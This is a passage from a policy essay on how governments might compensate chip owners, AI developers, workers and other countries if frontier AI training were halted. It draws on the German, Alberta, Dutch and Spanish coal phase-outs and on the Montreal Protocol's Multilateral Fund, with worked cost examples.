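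Moral hazard is a smaller problem for workers, because few people would train as electricians in the hope of compensation. But if the payment depends on low earnings, it discourages them from taking a new job. A fixed sum avoids this, for the same reason it works for landowners. Compensating workers would also be fairly cheap. If 200,000 people each lost $105,000, the six-year loss in the earlier example, repaying them in full would cost $21 billion, about a quarter of the lowest estimate of the loss on hyperscalers' equipment. The actual cost would probably be much lower, since most builders would soon find other work. AI researchers with large shareholdings have a claim more like an investor's.

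### Users and patients who would wait

The people who would have benefited from better models could lose more than anyone else from a halt, although they would pay nothing directly. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) complained in September that he had found no great analysis of how much benefit would be lost per year of a halt. The post proposes a thought experiment in which the leading models of 2026 become freely available and training stops, but people can still make small adjustments to the models, build better software around them and reorganize companies to use them. The loss is the additional progress that would have happened without the halt. Guthmann does not estimate its size.

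Jones gives a way to put a value on the other side. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. For how much to spend on making AI safer, he derives a simple rule:

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Jones takes 1% as a plausible risk of extinction and values a life at 180 years of consumption. He assumes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its level, a ratio of 0.01. Multiplying the risk, the value of a life and this ratio gives 1.8%. In his full model, the recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP a year with standard assumptions and more than 8% on average across many others. It is zero in some cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

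Jones assumes that AI development continues, so these percentages don't measure the value of a halt, but we can estimate it using the same value of life. If a halt lowered the risk of everyone dying by a tenth of a percentage point, it would be worth $10,000 to each American, or about $3.4 trillion in total. That is more than ten times the highest estimate of the loss on hyperscalers' equipment, so the country could afford to compensate the owners. But compensation counts as spending on safety only if the halt would not have happened without it, because the payments themselves make nobody safer.

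Delayed cures change the calculation. Suppose stronger AI would lead to drugs that save 50,000 American lives a year, and a halt delays them by one year. If the halt lowers everyone's risk of dying from AI by 0.1 percentage points, it saves 340,000 American lives on average, far more than are lost to the delay. If it lowers the risk by only 0.01 points, it saves 34,000, fewer than are lost. The break-even reduction is about 0.015 points. Nobody knows the real figures, and a halt saves no one if the same dangerous system arrives a year later. Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

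An honest application of Kaldor's test has to include these patients, but paying them individually is hardly possible because no one could tell which of them would have been saved by a model that was never trained. Most users benefit from the added safety, which weakens their claim to a separate payment, but patients who die during the delay do not receive that benefit. An exemption for medical research, or more public money for it, would help such patients more than a compensation fund.

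### Why protecting profits can be cheap

Even where compensation is justified, a company's loss can be much smaller than what it appears to pay. *Neutralizing the Adverse Industry Impacts of CO2 Abatement Policies* (Bovenberg and Goulder, 2001) modeled the American economy under limits on carbon emissions. It found that refunding every dollar of carbon tax would leave energy companies far richer than before the policy, because they pass most of the tax on to their customers. The government can preserve their profits by giving up only a small part of the revenue, at a relatively small cost to the economy.

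For example, a hypothetical fuel company sells 100 tons of fuel at a profit of $5 a ton, and the government then taxes each ton $20. The company raises its price by $18 a ton and sells 90 tons. It pays $1,800 in tax, but its profit falls by only $230, from $500 to $270. A payment of $230, or 13% of the tax, would cover the whole loss. Refunding all of the tax would leave the company $1,570 better off than before the tax.

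A training halt lowers the rents chip owners earn, so they can't pass on their loss. A ban also raises no revenue to compensate them. Governments would have to find the money elsewhere or, if they allowed some training, sell the right to do it.

Developers are closer to the fuel company. As in the earlier example, a halt might let their current models earn profits for longer. Kaplow points out that exempting existing producers from a ban can leave them better off than before, because the ban keeps out new competitors. An AI company seeking compensation for its canceled model should therefore subtract what the halt added to the value of its old ones.

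## Coal phase-outs: auctions, negotiated payments and regional aid

Between 2015 and 2020, the Canadian province of Alberta, the Netherlands, Spain and Germany all began phasing out coal power. Each had to decide whom to compensate and how to measure their losses. Germany spent the most and left the fullest public record.

A German law of August 2020 requires coal power to end by 2038 at the latest. The government held auctions for hard-coal plants and negotiated with RWE and LEAG, which owned about 90% of the lignite capacity. Many companies burn hard coal, which can be shipped from as far away as Australia. Lignite, a soft brown coal, holds so little energy for its weight that power plants stand beside the mines.

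### Germany's auctions for hard-coal plants

In a reverse auction, owners bid the payment they would accept to close, and the lowest bids win. Germany was the only country to have closed coal plants this way, according to *The economics of coal phaseouts* (Srivastav and Zaehringer, 2024). Owners of hard-coal plants and small lignite plants named a price per megawatt of capacity. The law set a maximum price for each round, and each winner received the amount it had bid, according to the network regulator's *Coal phase-out under KVBG Act* (Bundesnetzagentur, 2021).

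When owners offered more capacity than a round needed, the regulator ranked the bids by what they cost per tonne of carbon dioxide:

score = bid per megawatt ÷ yearly emissions per megawatt

Suppose one owner bids €60,000 per megawatt for a plant that emits 5,000 tonnes a year per megawatt, and another bids €45,000 for a plant that emits 3,000. Their scores are €12 and €15 a tonne, so the first owner wins with the lower score, despite bidding more per megawatt.

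| Round | Ceiling (€ per MW) | Winning bids (€ per MW) | Capacity that won (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2020) | 165,000 | 6,047 to 150,000 | 4,788 |
| 2 (2021) | 155,000 | 0 to 59,000 | 1,514 |
| 3 (2021) | 155,000 | 0 to 155,000 | 2,133 |
| 4 (2021) | 116,000 | 75,000 to 116,000 | 532 |
| 5 (2022) | 107,000 | at most 107,000 | about 1,000 |
| 6 (2022) | 98,000 | at most 98,000 | 472 |
| 7 (2023) | 89,000 | 45,000 to 85,200 | 280 |

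The price depended heavily on competition. In the first round, owners offered far more than the 4,000 megawatts the regulator wanted, and the average winning bid was €66,259, or 40% of the ceiling, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity* (2020). The second round was also competitive, and no winner received more than €59,000, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of second coal phase-out tendering process* (2021). Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process* (2021) reports that owners then offered less capacity than the regulator wanted, so every bid won, including those at the ceiling, and the average rose to €102,799. But in the fourth round, the highest winning bid equaled the ceiling even though owners again offered more than enough capacity, Clean Energy Wire reports.

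Owners also had a reason to bid low, because they risked having to close later without compensation. If a later round fell short of its target, the regulator would order the oldest plants to stop burning coal and their owners would receive nothing. After the last auction, no owner ordered to close a plant would be compensated. Suppose an owner expects a profit of €15,000 per megawatt each year. If an uncompensated ban is five years away, the owner gives up at most €75,000 per megawatt by closing now. If the ban is two years away, a payment of €30,000 per megawatt is enough to cover the loss.

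The seventh round fell 262 megawatts short, so the regulator banned coal, as it had threatened, at an EnBW plant with a capacity of almost 780 megawatts, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023). Over all seven rounds, the government paid the owners of 41 plants, with a combined capacity of about 10.7 gigawatts, to stop burning coal, and banned coal at three more plants without paying their owners.

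The auctions were cheap. Hertie School's *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros* (2023) reports that Silvana Tiedemann and Finn Müller-Hansen put the cost at about €700 million as of early 2023. That is roughly €70,000 per megawatt.

Some of the plants chosen for closure, however, were surprisingly new. Vattenfall was among the first-round winners, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Germany awards EUR 317 million in coal capacity closure tender* (2020), and its Moorburg plant in Hamburg had opened only in 2015. The consultancy Frontier Economics, in *How (not) to auction the phase-out of coal*, blames the scoring rule and the falling ceilings for closing efficient modern plants while older ones kept running. The scoring rule counted emissions per megawatt of capacity, so a modern plant that ran most of the year could beat an old one that seldom ran. But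 a plant's age is a poor guide to the cost of closing it, because the owner of a new plant that is going to lose money gives up less than the owner of a profitable old one.

The energy crisis of 2022 raised electricity prices so far that owners expected to earn more by running their plants than the auctions' falling price ceilings would pay them to close. In the sixth round, the regulator wanted to close 698 megawatts but accepted only one plant, of 472 megawatts, according to Enerdata's *Germany awards contract for the closure of Onyx's Zolling coal plant*. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany continues coal exit auctions amid energy crisis* describes how the government held that auction while trying to keep other coal plants open for longer. The government also let some plants that were due to close return to the market temporarily.

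Some owners would probably have closed without payment. Those who bid zero presumably wanted to close anyway, and the auction rightly paid them nothing. But an owner in the same position could have asked for €155,000 in the third round and received it. In September 2025, the regulator found that it needed no bans to meet the 2028 target because enough plants were already leaving the market (Bundesnetzagentur, *Coal phase-out*, 2025).

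### The lignite contracts

An auction between two companies would have had little competition. Germany also argued that closing a lignite plant changes the plans for the mine beside it, which take many years to redraw. The government therefore negotiated closing dates and payments together, agreeing to pay RWE €2.6 billion and LEAG €1.75 billion. In return, the companies gave up their right to sue or seek arbitration.

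The plants on the companies' closing schedules have a total capacity of about 15.5 gigawatts, so the €4.35 billion comes to roughly €280,000 per megawatt, four times the auction average. The comparison is a little unfair to the lignite companies because their payments also cover mines and arrive over many years. But according to a cabinet paper of June 2020, published by Klimareporter (2020), the money pays only for closures up to 2030, which would make the rate higher still. Srivastav and Zaehringer see a general weakness in such negotiations, because a company knows its own costs better than the government does.

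Germany told the European Commission that it had also considered relying on the European carbon market, setting a minimum carbon price, or ordering closures without payment. It rejected the first two mainly because under them it could not have planned when each plant would close. It thought unpaid closure would interfere too strongly with property rights.

### Whether RWE and LEAG received too much

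European Union law generally forbids governments from favoring a company with public money unless the European Commission approves. The Commission began an in-depth review of both payments in March 2021 and published its reasoning on RWE in *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/2418* (2024).

RWE argued that the €2.6 billion wasn't a subsidy, since it only compensated the company for damage to its property, and cited the nuclear exit as a parallel. Eight local energy companies replied that 13 of RWE's 16 units had started running by 1976 and must have earned back their cost long ago. They also cited a 2018 paper by the German parliament's research service, which concluded that the state could in principle close such plants without paying. Germany conceded that 14 of the 16 units would have had no accounting value left by their closing dates.

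A plant with no accounting value can still earn money, so accounting values alone don't settle whether RWE was overpaid. The Commission objected mainly to how Germany had estimated what the plants would have earned without the ban. Germany's first calculation assumed that some plants would run for up to 70 years and counted profits as late as 2061. It used price forecasts from 2018, although carbon had since become more expensive, and left out the mines' fixed costs.

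FÖS (2020), a German think tank that studies environmental taxes, cited similar doubts from the Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute. The institute found LEAG's payment unjustified in every case it considered. For RWE, it calculated a fair payment of €1.66 billion to €2.66 billion, depending on the cost of rebuilding the mines, so the agreed €2.6 billion was close to the top of the range.

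Germany then narrowed its calculation to eight RWE units that closed or were due to close by March 2025, and counted only their lost profits through 2026. For most of the units that had already closed, it used market prices from just before the closure. The lost profits had a present value of €2.2 billion, compared with €1.7 billion for the payments, which RWE receives in installments through 2029. The Commission doubted the profits for 2026, but the total was still €2.0 billion without them. The Commission approved the payments in December 2023.

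The energy crisis strongly affected this result. The government signed the contract in February 2021, and the average wholesale price of electricity in Germany rose from €30.5 per megawatt-hour in 2020 to €235.4 in 2022. Germany claimed no lost profits for the first unit to close, at the end of 2020. The review shows fairly convincingly that RWE ultimately received no more than it gave up, but not that €2.6 billion was a sensible estimate when the two sides agreed on it. In October 2022, RWE also agreed to close its three newest units in 2030 instead of 2038 for no extra money. In exchange, two older units could run 15 months longer while prices were high.

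For LEAG, Germany replaced most of the guesswork with a formula. The new terms are in the Bundestag's *Änderungsvertrag zum öffentlich-rechtlichen Vertrag zur Reduzierung und Beendigung der Braunkohleverstromung in Deutschland* (2025) ("Amendment to the public-law contract on reducing and ending lignite power in Germany"). LEAG gets back about €377 million that it had already paid in and receives five installments of €91.5 million. The rest, up to a total of €1.75 billion, depends on what each unit would have earned after it closed. In simplified form:

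payment for a year = (electricity price + side income − fuel − carbon − avoidable fixed costs) × capacity × profitable hours

Suppose electricity sells for €100 per megawatt-hour, with no side income. Fuel and materials would have cost €7, carbon permits €65, and running the plant and mine €23, leaving a profit of €5. A 750-megawatt unit with 5,000 profitable hours would bring LEAG €18.75 million for that year, or nothing if carbon permits cost €5 more per megawatt-hour.

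The formula applies for up to five years after a unit closes and stops early if it yields zero or less for two years in a row. Taxpayers therefore pay little if coal becomes unprofitable. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Energie* (2025), a committee report on the change, estimates that the regulator needs about four more staff to check the figures, at €0.6 million a year. One flaw is that LEAG usually loses the formula payment for any unit it closes ahead of schedule, which gives it a reason to keep a unit open through unprofitable years.

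The Commission approved the payment to LEAG in November 2025. It concluded that the revised terms would not overcompensate the company, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission approves up to €1.75 billion German measure to support LEAG*.

### Older workers and coal regions

Germany supports older coal workers with *adjustment pay*, an income that lasts until their pension starts. Workers aged 58 or over who lose their jobs in coal plants or lignite mines can receive it for up to five years, and the government has budgeted up to €4.8 billion for it. The 2021 lignite contract, as published by the Bundestag, also includes a clause on adjustment pay. The compensation for owners is partly meant for workers too. In June 2024, the economy ministry said about €1.2 billion of LEAG's compensation was for social costs and for reshaping the mines, according to a Reuters report carried by World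 Energy.

Adjustment pay suits a 60-year-old miner who would struggle to find similar work, but it doesn't help a 40-year-old, who needs another job nearby. The government hoped to create such jobs with a separate program of up to €40 billion for coal regions through 2038. About €17 billion of it is for Lusatia, the mining region in eastern Germany where LEAG operates. Planned projects there include turning a hospital in Cottbus into a university hospital, expanding the city's railway works and adding a second track to a rail line, according to the local news site Niederlausitz aktuell.

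The regions stand to receive about nine times as much as the plant owners. Only around 20,000 people worked directly in German lignite when the law passed, so the regional aid amounts to about €2 million per job. The money is also meant for other residents, and for places that had been losing people and industry since German reunification.

It is too early to say whether the program has succeeded. The railway works opened its first new hall in January 2024, with plans for 1,200 jobs, but hospitals and rail lines take much longer to change a local economy. There is encouraging evidence from an older program that subsidized manufacturers investing in eastern Germany. Siegloch, Wehrhöfer and Etzel found that cutting its subsidy rate by one percentage point reduced manufacturing employment by about 1%. Grants to employers can evidently create jobs, but public buildings and railways may do so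 only if employers follow.

### Alberta: yearly payments for unused years

Alberta announced in November 2015 that it would end pollution from coal power by 2030. Canada's federal rules already required 12 of the province's 18 coal units to close by then. The other six were newer and could have run for decades. A year later, the province agreed to pay their owners, TransAlta, Capital Power and ATCO, a total of C$97 million a year for 14 years, or about C$1.36 billion. The money came from a carbon charge on large industrial polluters.

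The province based the sum on the plants' book value, meaning what their owners had spent and not yet written off, and paid for the share that belonged to the years after 2030. Suppose a plant has a book value of C$600 million and could run for another 40 years, 25 of them after 2030:

C$600 million × 25/40 = C$375 million

This method is simple and doesn't rely on forecasts of future profits, which companies could inflate. But it also leaves out the plant's value in other uses. The owners converted units to burn natural gas and kept using the turbines, sites and power lines. A rising carbon price had made coal less attractive, and Alberta burned its last coal for electricity in June 2024, more than six years early. The yearly payments still run until 2030.

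Alberta compensated the power companies but paid nothing to the companies that mined the coal. Westmoreland, an American mining company, claimed about C$470 million under the North American Free Trade Agreement, arguing that its exclusion was unfair. The arbitrators dismissed the case in 2022 without deciding that question, because the company that brought the claim did not yet own the mines when Alberta acted. The province set up a C$40 million fund for mine and plant workers, which topped up unemployment benefits to 75% of previous earnings for a limited time.

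### The Netherlands: ten years' notice

The Dutch government announced in 2017 that it would ban coal power, and parliament passed the law in 2019. The three newest plants may burn coal until the end of 2029. Their owners receive no payment for the ban itself, and their attempts to win one through the courts and arbitration failed.

An older plant, Hemweg in Amsterdam, had to close at the end of 2019, five years earlier than first planned. Its owner, Vattenfall, had almost no time to adapt, and the government paid it €52.5 million. That is about €80,000 per megawatt, close to the average in the German auctions.

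Giving coal plants long notice costs taxpayers little, but it left the Dutch government with few good options when it wanted faster cuts. In 2021, it offered the owner of a Rotterdam plant up to €212.5 million to close early. The owner declined in 2022, when high electricity prices had made running the plant more profitable. The government also limited coal plants to 35% of their output from January 2022, but dropped the limit in June because gas was scarce, and had to compensate the owners for the months it was in force.

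### Spain: an agreement with the miners

Spain paid workers and regions but not the owners of power plants. European rules required mines that depended on subsidies to close by the end of 2018 or repay the money. In October 2018, the government signed an agreement with the mining unions and the industry's association. The agreement offered early retirement to miners aged 48 or over and to some younger miners with long service, severance pay to others, and €250 million for the mining regions. The cost was manageable because fewer than 2,000 workers remained in the mines concerned.

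The power plants closed soon afterward because they were no longer profitable. Their owners would have had to install expensive equipment to meet European pollution limits, and the price of carbon permits had risen. About half of the country's coal plants shut on a single day in June 2020. In a second agreement, the government, the unions and the power companies promised to retrain staff and give local people priority for work such as dismantling the plants.

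Spain also reused the coal plants' grid connections. At Andorra, in Teruel province, the government offered the connection to wind and solar developers and judged them partly on the jobs and training they promised. Endesa, which had owned the coal plant, won in November 2022, more than two years after the plant closed. A solar farm also needs far fewer permanent staff than a coal plant.

### How AI differs from coal

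Most of RWE's units had run for about 50 years, and the company had recovered their cost. AI equipment is new and wears out quickly. With ten years' notice, nearly all existing chips would reach the end of their useful lives before a halt, but a government that feared a catastrophe within a year or two would have to act while most of the equipment still had a high book value.

That makes Alberta's method risky for AI. For the one-gigawatt campus in the earlier example, paying the equipment's full book value of $16.8 billion would give the owner two to four times what the halt cost, because the chips could still run inference. A government would first have to subtract the chips' value for inference, just as Alberta should have subtracted the value of converting its coal plants to gas.

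Coal's decline helped governments negotiate, because many owners expected lower profits each year and feared a later ban without compensation. Owners of AI chips may expect their profits to grow, in which case they would ask for more. The German energy crisis shows how quickly a fixed offer can become too low when an industry's profits suddenly rise. AI developers resemble the lignite companies more than the hard-coal owners, because there are few of them and each knows far more about its plans than any official does. Chips have more owners, so an auction for them would be more likely to attract competing bids.

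When a coal plant closed, other plants could supply the electricity. Germany estimated that its wholesale electricity would have been only 1.7% cheaper in 2023, and 3.2% cheaper in 2026, if the lignite plants had stayed open. Under a worldwide training halt, users could keep today's models, but no supplier could offer them better ones, and compensating AI companies' owners would not make up for that loss.

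Closing a coal plant is normally permanent, so a government can count the years of operation lost and pay for them. A training halt might end after two years or last for decades. Suppose a chip with five years left would earn $3,000 a year less during a halt. Paying for all five years would take $15,000, but the owner would lose only $6,000 if the halt ended after two. LEAG's formula suits this uncertainty better than a fixed sum, because the government calculates each year's payment from that year's market.

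## The Montreal Protocol: paying countries to switch

Each coal phase-out took place within one country, whose taxpayers or consumers covered the payments. A worldwide halt to frontier training would also need the cooperation of countries that are behind in AI and hope to catch up. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, faced a similar problem and solved it partly with money.

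The treaty mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that cooled refrigerators, propelled sprays, filled foam and cleaned electronics. High in the atmosphere, sunlight breaks CFCs apart, and the chlorine they release destroys ozone, which shields people from radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Under the 1987 terms, rich countries would cut CFC production and use to half of 1986 levels by 1999, while developing countries could at first use more, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (1999). The treaty included no fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes.

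China and India initially stayed out of the Montreal Protocol. In 1990, governments agreed in London to create the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if those two countries joined. Both joined within two years. Later agreements required rich countries to stop making CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with small exceptions.

### Who pays into the Multilateral Fund

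Every three years, a panel of experts estimates how much money developing countries will need to comply, and governments then negotiate a budget. Rich countries share the new contributions in proportion to what they pay the United Nations, with a limit of 22% for any one country, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Contributions by parties to the tenth replenishment of the Multilateral Fund*. Because developing countries don't contribute, the others pay a larger share than they do at the UN. Australia's UN share was 2.21%, but it paid 3.63% of the contributions for 2021 to 2023, or $17.2 million, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Scale of contributions for the Multilateral Fund for the triennium 2021–2023*.

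A committee of seven rich and seven developing countries decides how to spend the money, and UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the projects. From 1991 to 2025, governments pledged $5.14 billion, and the committee approved $4.49 billion, of which $3.90 billion had been paid out, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. The projects cover 144 countries. The hyperscalers are investing at a rate of more than $800 billion a year in 2026, which matches the Fund's 35 years of pledges in less than two and a half days.

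Countries that rely on such a fund also depend on its donors' goodwill. The budget for 2024 to 2026 was $965 million, the largest so far, according to the Multilateral Fund. During negotiations over the 2027 to 2029 budget, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the expert panel estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. Governments settled on $695 million, of which only $360 million is new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The other $335 million was left over from earlier budgets, so slow spending was a problem as well as reluctant donors. Schonhardt (2025) reports in *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol* that the United States has provided roughly a quarter of all the fund's money and that Donald Trump proposed ending US funding for the treaty.

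### What counts as an incremental cost

The Fund pays the *agreed incremental cost*, meaning the extra cost of complying with the ban rather than carrying on as before. The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* includes converting factories, retraining staff, buying patents and adapting technology to local conditions. It also covers plants that must close early or stand idle, if no new capacity replaces them. The committee must subtract savings, avoid counting any cost twice and choose the most cost-effective option. The Fund pays higher running costs only for a transition period.

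Suppose a factory makes 100,000 refrigerators a year, and new equipment for a safer coolant costs $1.5 million. The coolant adds $3 to the cost of each refrigerator, which the Fund covers for one year, and the new process saves $100,000 in materials. The incremental cost is:

$1.5 million + (100,000 × $3) − $100,000 = $1.7 million

If the owner also wants a faster assembly line, the Fund doesn't pay for it. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2010) records a rule that converted components should stay largely the same or improve only as much as the switch requires. The Fund also reduces grants to companies with owners in rich countries or large exports to them. If a company from a rich country owns 30% of the factory, the grant falls to $1.19 million.

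The Fund uses cutoff dates too. On September 21, 2007, governments decided to speed up the end of HCFCs, a group of chemicals that had replaced some CFCs. The committee had not yet settled which factories could receive money, and it later excluded production lines installed after that date. Because it chose the cutoff afterward, companies could not build factories just before it to qualify.

### Closing factories in India and China

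India was the world's second-largest CFC producer, according to edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs*. In 1999, the Fund agreed to give it $82 million over ten years. Down To Earth's *CFC phase out* describes most of this as compensation to producers for losses from meeting annual production ceilings. The treaty required developing countries to freeze production in 1999, halve it by 2005, cut it by 85% by 2007 and end it by 2010. India was making about 22,600 tonnes a year, so the grant came to roughly $3,600 per tonne of annual production. Edie reported that, also in 1999, the Fund approved $150 million to close all of China's CFC plants over ten years.

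The Fund makes such payments in instalments that depend on results. Under one typical agreement, published by UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, the committee promises money only "in principle". The country must accept independent verification that its factories have converted and that it has stayed within its annual limits. If it exceeds those limits, the committee can withhold or reduce the next payment. China and India ended nearly all CFC production ahead of the 2010 deadline, though the committee later revised both agreements so that the countries could make some for medical inhalers.

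A larger agreement followed in 2013, when the Fund offered China up to $385 million to end HCFC production by 2030. China promised to dismantle the production lines and not to switch funded plants to making HCFCs as a raw material for other chemicals, according to UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*. UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013) adds that the deal covered plants that were already idle. Otherwise, their owners could have restarted them when other plants closed and prices rose.

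Verification at factories did not catch everything. Rigby and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China*, used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to show that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes more of a banned CFC each year than it had a few years earlier. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, points out in its *EIA Briefing to the 97th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2025) that every year since 2014, developing countries have reported making more HCFCs than they used, which leaves a large surplus to explain.

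Unlike secret production of ozone-depleting chemicals, a secret training run would leave no chemical in the air for other countries to measure. Large data centers can be detected by their size and electricity use, but Scher (2025) concedes in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that smaller ones would be much harder to find. An AI fund would therefore have more trouble than the Multilateral Fund checking whether recipients had done what it paid them to do.

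### Free allowances, then a tax

Chemical companies in rich countries received no money from the Fund, but the US government gave existing producers free, tradable allowances to make CFCs, divided according to their 1986 output. The production limit made CFCs scarce and raised their price, so companies with allowances could profit from it.

Suppose a company makes 100 tonnes at a cost of $900 a tonne and sells them for $1,000 a tonne, for a profit of $10,000. The government then limits it to 80 tonnes, and the price rises to $2,000. The company's profit rises to $88,000, and its customers pay for the increase. If the government adds a tax of $900 a tonne, the company can't pass it on, because buyers won't take all 80 tonnes at more than $2,000. It pays $72,000 in tax and keeps $16,000, which is still more than it earned before the limit.

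Congress introduced a tax of this kind in 1990. It started at $1.37 a pound for the most common CFCs, which had sold for well under a dollar, and reached $5.35 by 1995. The tax recovered part of the producers' gain, but the money went into the federal budget rather than to the drivers and shopkeepers who paid more to keep their air conditioners and refrigerators running. High prices also encouraged smuggling.

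If an AI agreement allowed a limited amount of training, training permits would be valuable for the same reason. A government that gave them to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for free might make those companies richer than they were before the limit. It could auction the permits instead, or tax the training.

### Why the industry agreed

One explanation for the chemical companies' consent is that they could sell the substitutes. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had the laboratories to develop new coolants and could expect higher prices for them. But the prospect of a ban also led to the substitutes. DuPont had stopped most of its research on them around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation seemed likely again.

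Fear of patchwork rules explains the timing better. The United States had banned CFCs in most sprays in 1978, while most European countries had not. In the mid-1980s, a lawsuit by environmentalists was pushing the US government toward further limits, so American producers risked losing more of their home market while European competitors carried on. In September 1986, the American producers' industry group endorsed international limits.

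Neither explanation fully accounts for DuPont's promise in March 1988 to stop making CFCs, which went further than the treaty then required. DuPont made the promise less than two weeks after a scientific panel reported that ozone was thinning over the northern hemisphere as well as Antarctica. It had said in the 1970s that it would stop if the evidence showed harm. It may also have worried about lawsuits from people with skin cancer, though there is little direct evidence of that. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, so it could afford to stop.

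Trade restrictions mattered more to governments than to DuPont. Members of the treaty could not trade CFCs, or certain products containing them, with countries that had not joined. A country that exported refrigerators could therefore lose its customers in member countries if it refused to join.

Business support lasted because the treaty also created customers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce backed later limits on HFCs, which had replaced CFCs but strongly warm the climate. A former Senate staff member told Schonhardt that the Fund was critical to creating markets in developing countries for American products, so some of the donors' money returned to their own industries. Similarly, an AI fund that paid for other countries' access to existing models would bring revenue to the companies that had to stop training.

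### How payments for destroying HFC-23 produced more of it

HFC-23 is a gas that forms as a by-product when factories make HCFC-22, a common coolant. In the carbon market set up under the Kyoto Protocol, a separate climate treaty, one tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A factory in a developing country could therefore sell 11,700 carbon credits for each tonne of HFC-23 it burned, although burning the gas was very cheap.

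Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, which sells for $15 million, and 300 tonnes of HFC-23. At $10 a credit, destroying the by-product earns:

300 × 11,700 × $10 = $35.1 million

The waste is now worth more than twice as much as the product. If the factory could have reduced the by-product to 200 tonnes through careful operation, doing so would lose it $11.7 million in credits. *Is the global carbon market working?* (Wara, 2007) estimated that buyers would pay up to €4.7 billion for HFC-23 credits, while destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million.

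The rules limited credits to existing factories and capped the share of by-product that counted, which weakened the incentive but still rewarded factories for producing up to the cap. The clearest evidence that factories responded to such incentives comes from Russia, where a related scheme had looser limits. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) found that factories there produced more waste gas than ever before once they could earn credits for the extra gas. The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in 2013.

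India later took a cheaper approach, ordering its chemical companies in 2016 to collect and destroy HFC-23. It expected the order to prevent emissions equal to nearly half a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over 15 years, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Climate*. But in November 2026, governments were still discussing why the atmosphere contained more HFC-23 than countries' reports implied. They encouraged countries to share measurements voluntarily and asked the treaty's scientific panel for further analysis.

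A government that paid AI companies for each training run they canceled would risk the same result, because companies would plan extra runs just to cancel them. It could avoid this by paying for chips that companies owned on a past date, or by banning the runs and paying only for the cost of stopping.

### What could replace frontier training?

Scher cites the Montreal Protocol as one of several signs that governments can regulate a dangerous technology, but doesn't suggest that regulating AI would be easy. He notes that AI is a much bigger industry, comparing a CFC market of around $10 billion with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion, 400 times as much. But this compares the size of a market with what investors think a company's future profits are worth. The hyperscalers' 2026 investment is a fairer comparison. It is about 28 times the CFC market after adjusting for inflation, close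 to Scher's own rough guess that AI is one and a half orders of magnitude (about 30 times) larger.

The difference in substitutes may matter more than the difference in size. CFCs cooled refrigerators because they evaporated at the right temperature, and they harmed the ozone layer because they contained chlorine. Chemists could therefore look for a chlorine-free liquid that evaporated at a similar temperature. In AI, customers pay for capability, which is also what supporters of a halt fear.

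Existing models would be a good substitute for many users. A hospital could keep using its current model for paperwork, and software companies could build better tools around it. Specialized models for predicting the weather or protein shapes might also stay below the training limit. But none of these would satisfy a developer that wants to overtake its competitors or an army that wants better AI than its enemy's.

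The closest equivalent to a new coolant would be a way to train more capable models that people could trust to be safe. Researchers might find one during a halt. But in 1987 chemists already had promising candidates to replace CFCs, and companies could plan around a date. AI companies can't do that, because nobody knows when a safe method will be ready or whether one exists.

### What to offer countries that are behind

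How much a country gives up depends on where governments set the limit. If they set it at the level of today's best models, countries that are behind could still catch up, much as developing countries could use more CFCs during their grace period. Under MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24 operations, a country that hadn't already trained a large model could never lawfully train one, while the United States and China would keep theirs. Such a country would have good reason to ask for something in return.

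Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries security and access to AI infrastructure, with sanctions if these incentives are not enough. They also mention the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that gave up nuclear weapons kept access to nuclear power. A similar agreement on AI might include cheap licenses for the best existing models and computing power to run them.

Computing power could be quite cheap to give away after a halt. In the earlier model, rents fall by 47% if demand for inference has an elasticity of 1. An H100 that had rented for $2.74 an hour would then cost about $1.45, and 10,000 of them would cost:

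10,000 × $1.45 × 8,760 hours = $127 million a year

Giving that many chips to each of 25 countries would cost about $3.2 billion a year. That is far more than the Multilateral Fund spends, but less than half a percent of what the hyperscalers invested in 2026.

A refrigerator factory keeps its new equipment even if the Fund runs out of money, but a country that uses a foreign company's model can lose access in a day, so it would probably want its own copy, on chips within its borders. That would create more sites for inspectors to check and more chances for someone to steal or modify the model. Licensing could also cause conflict. C2ES's *Technological Change in the Production Sector under the Montreal Protocol* (2015) discusses how patents on new coolants might hold developing countries back, and suggests that the Fund could pay for open licenses to specific technologies. An AI fund could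 buy such a license once for all its members, instead of leaving each country to bargain alone.

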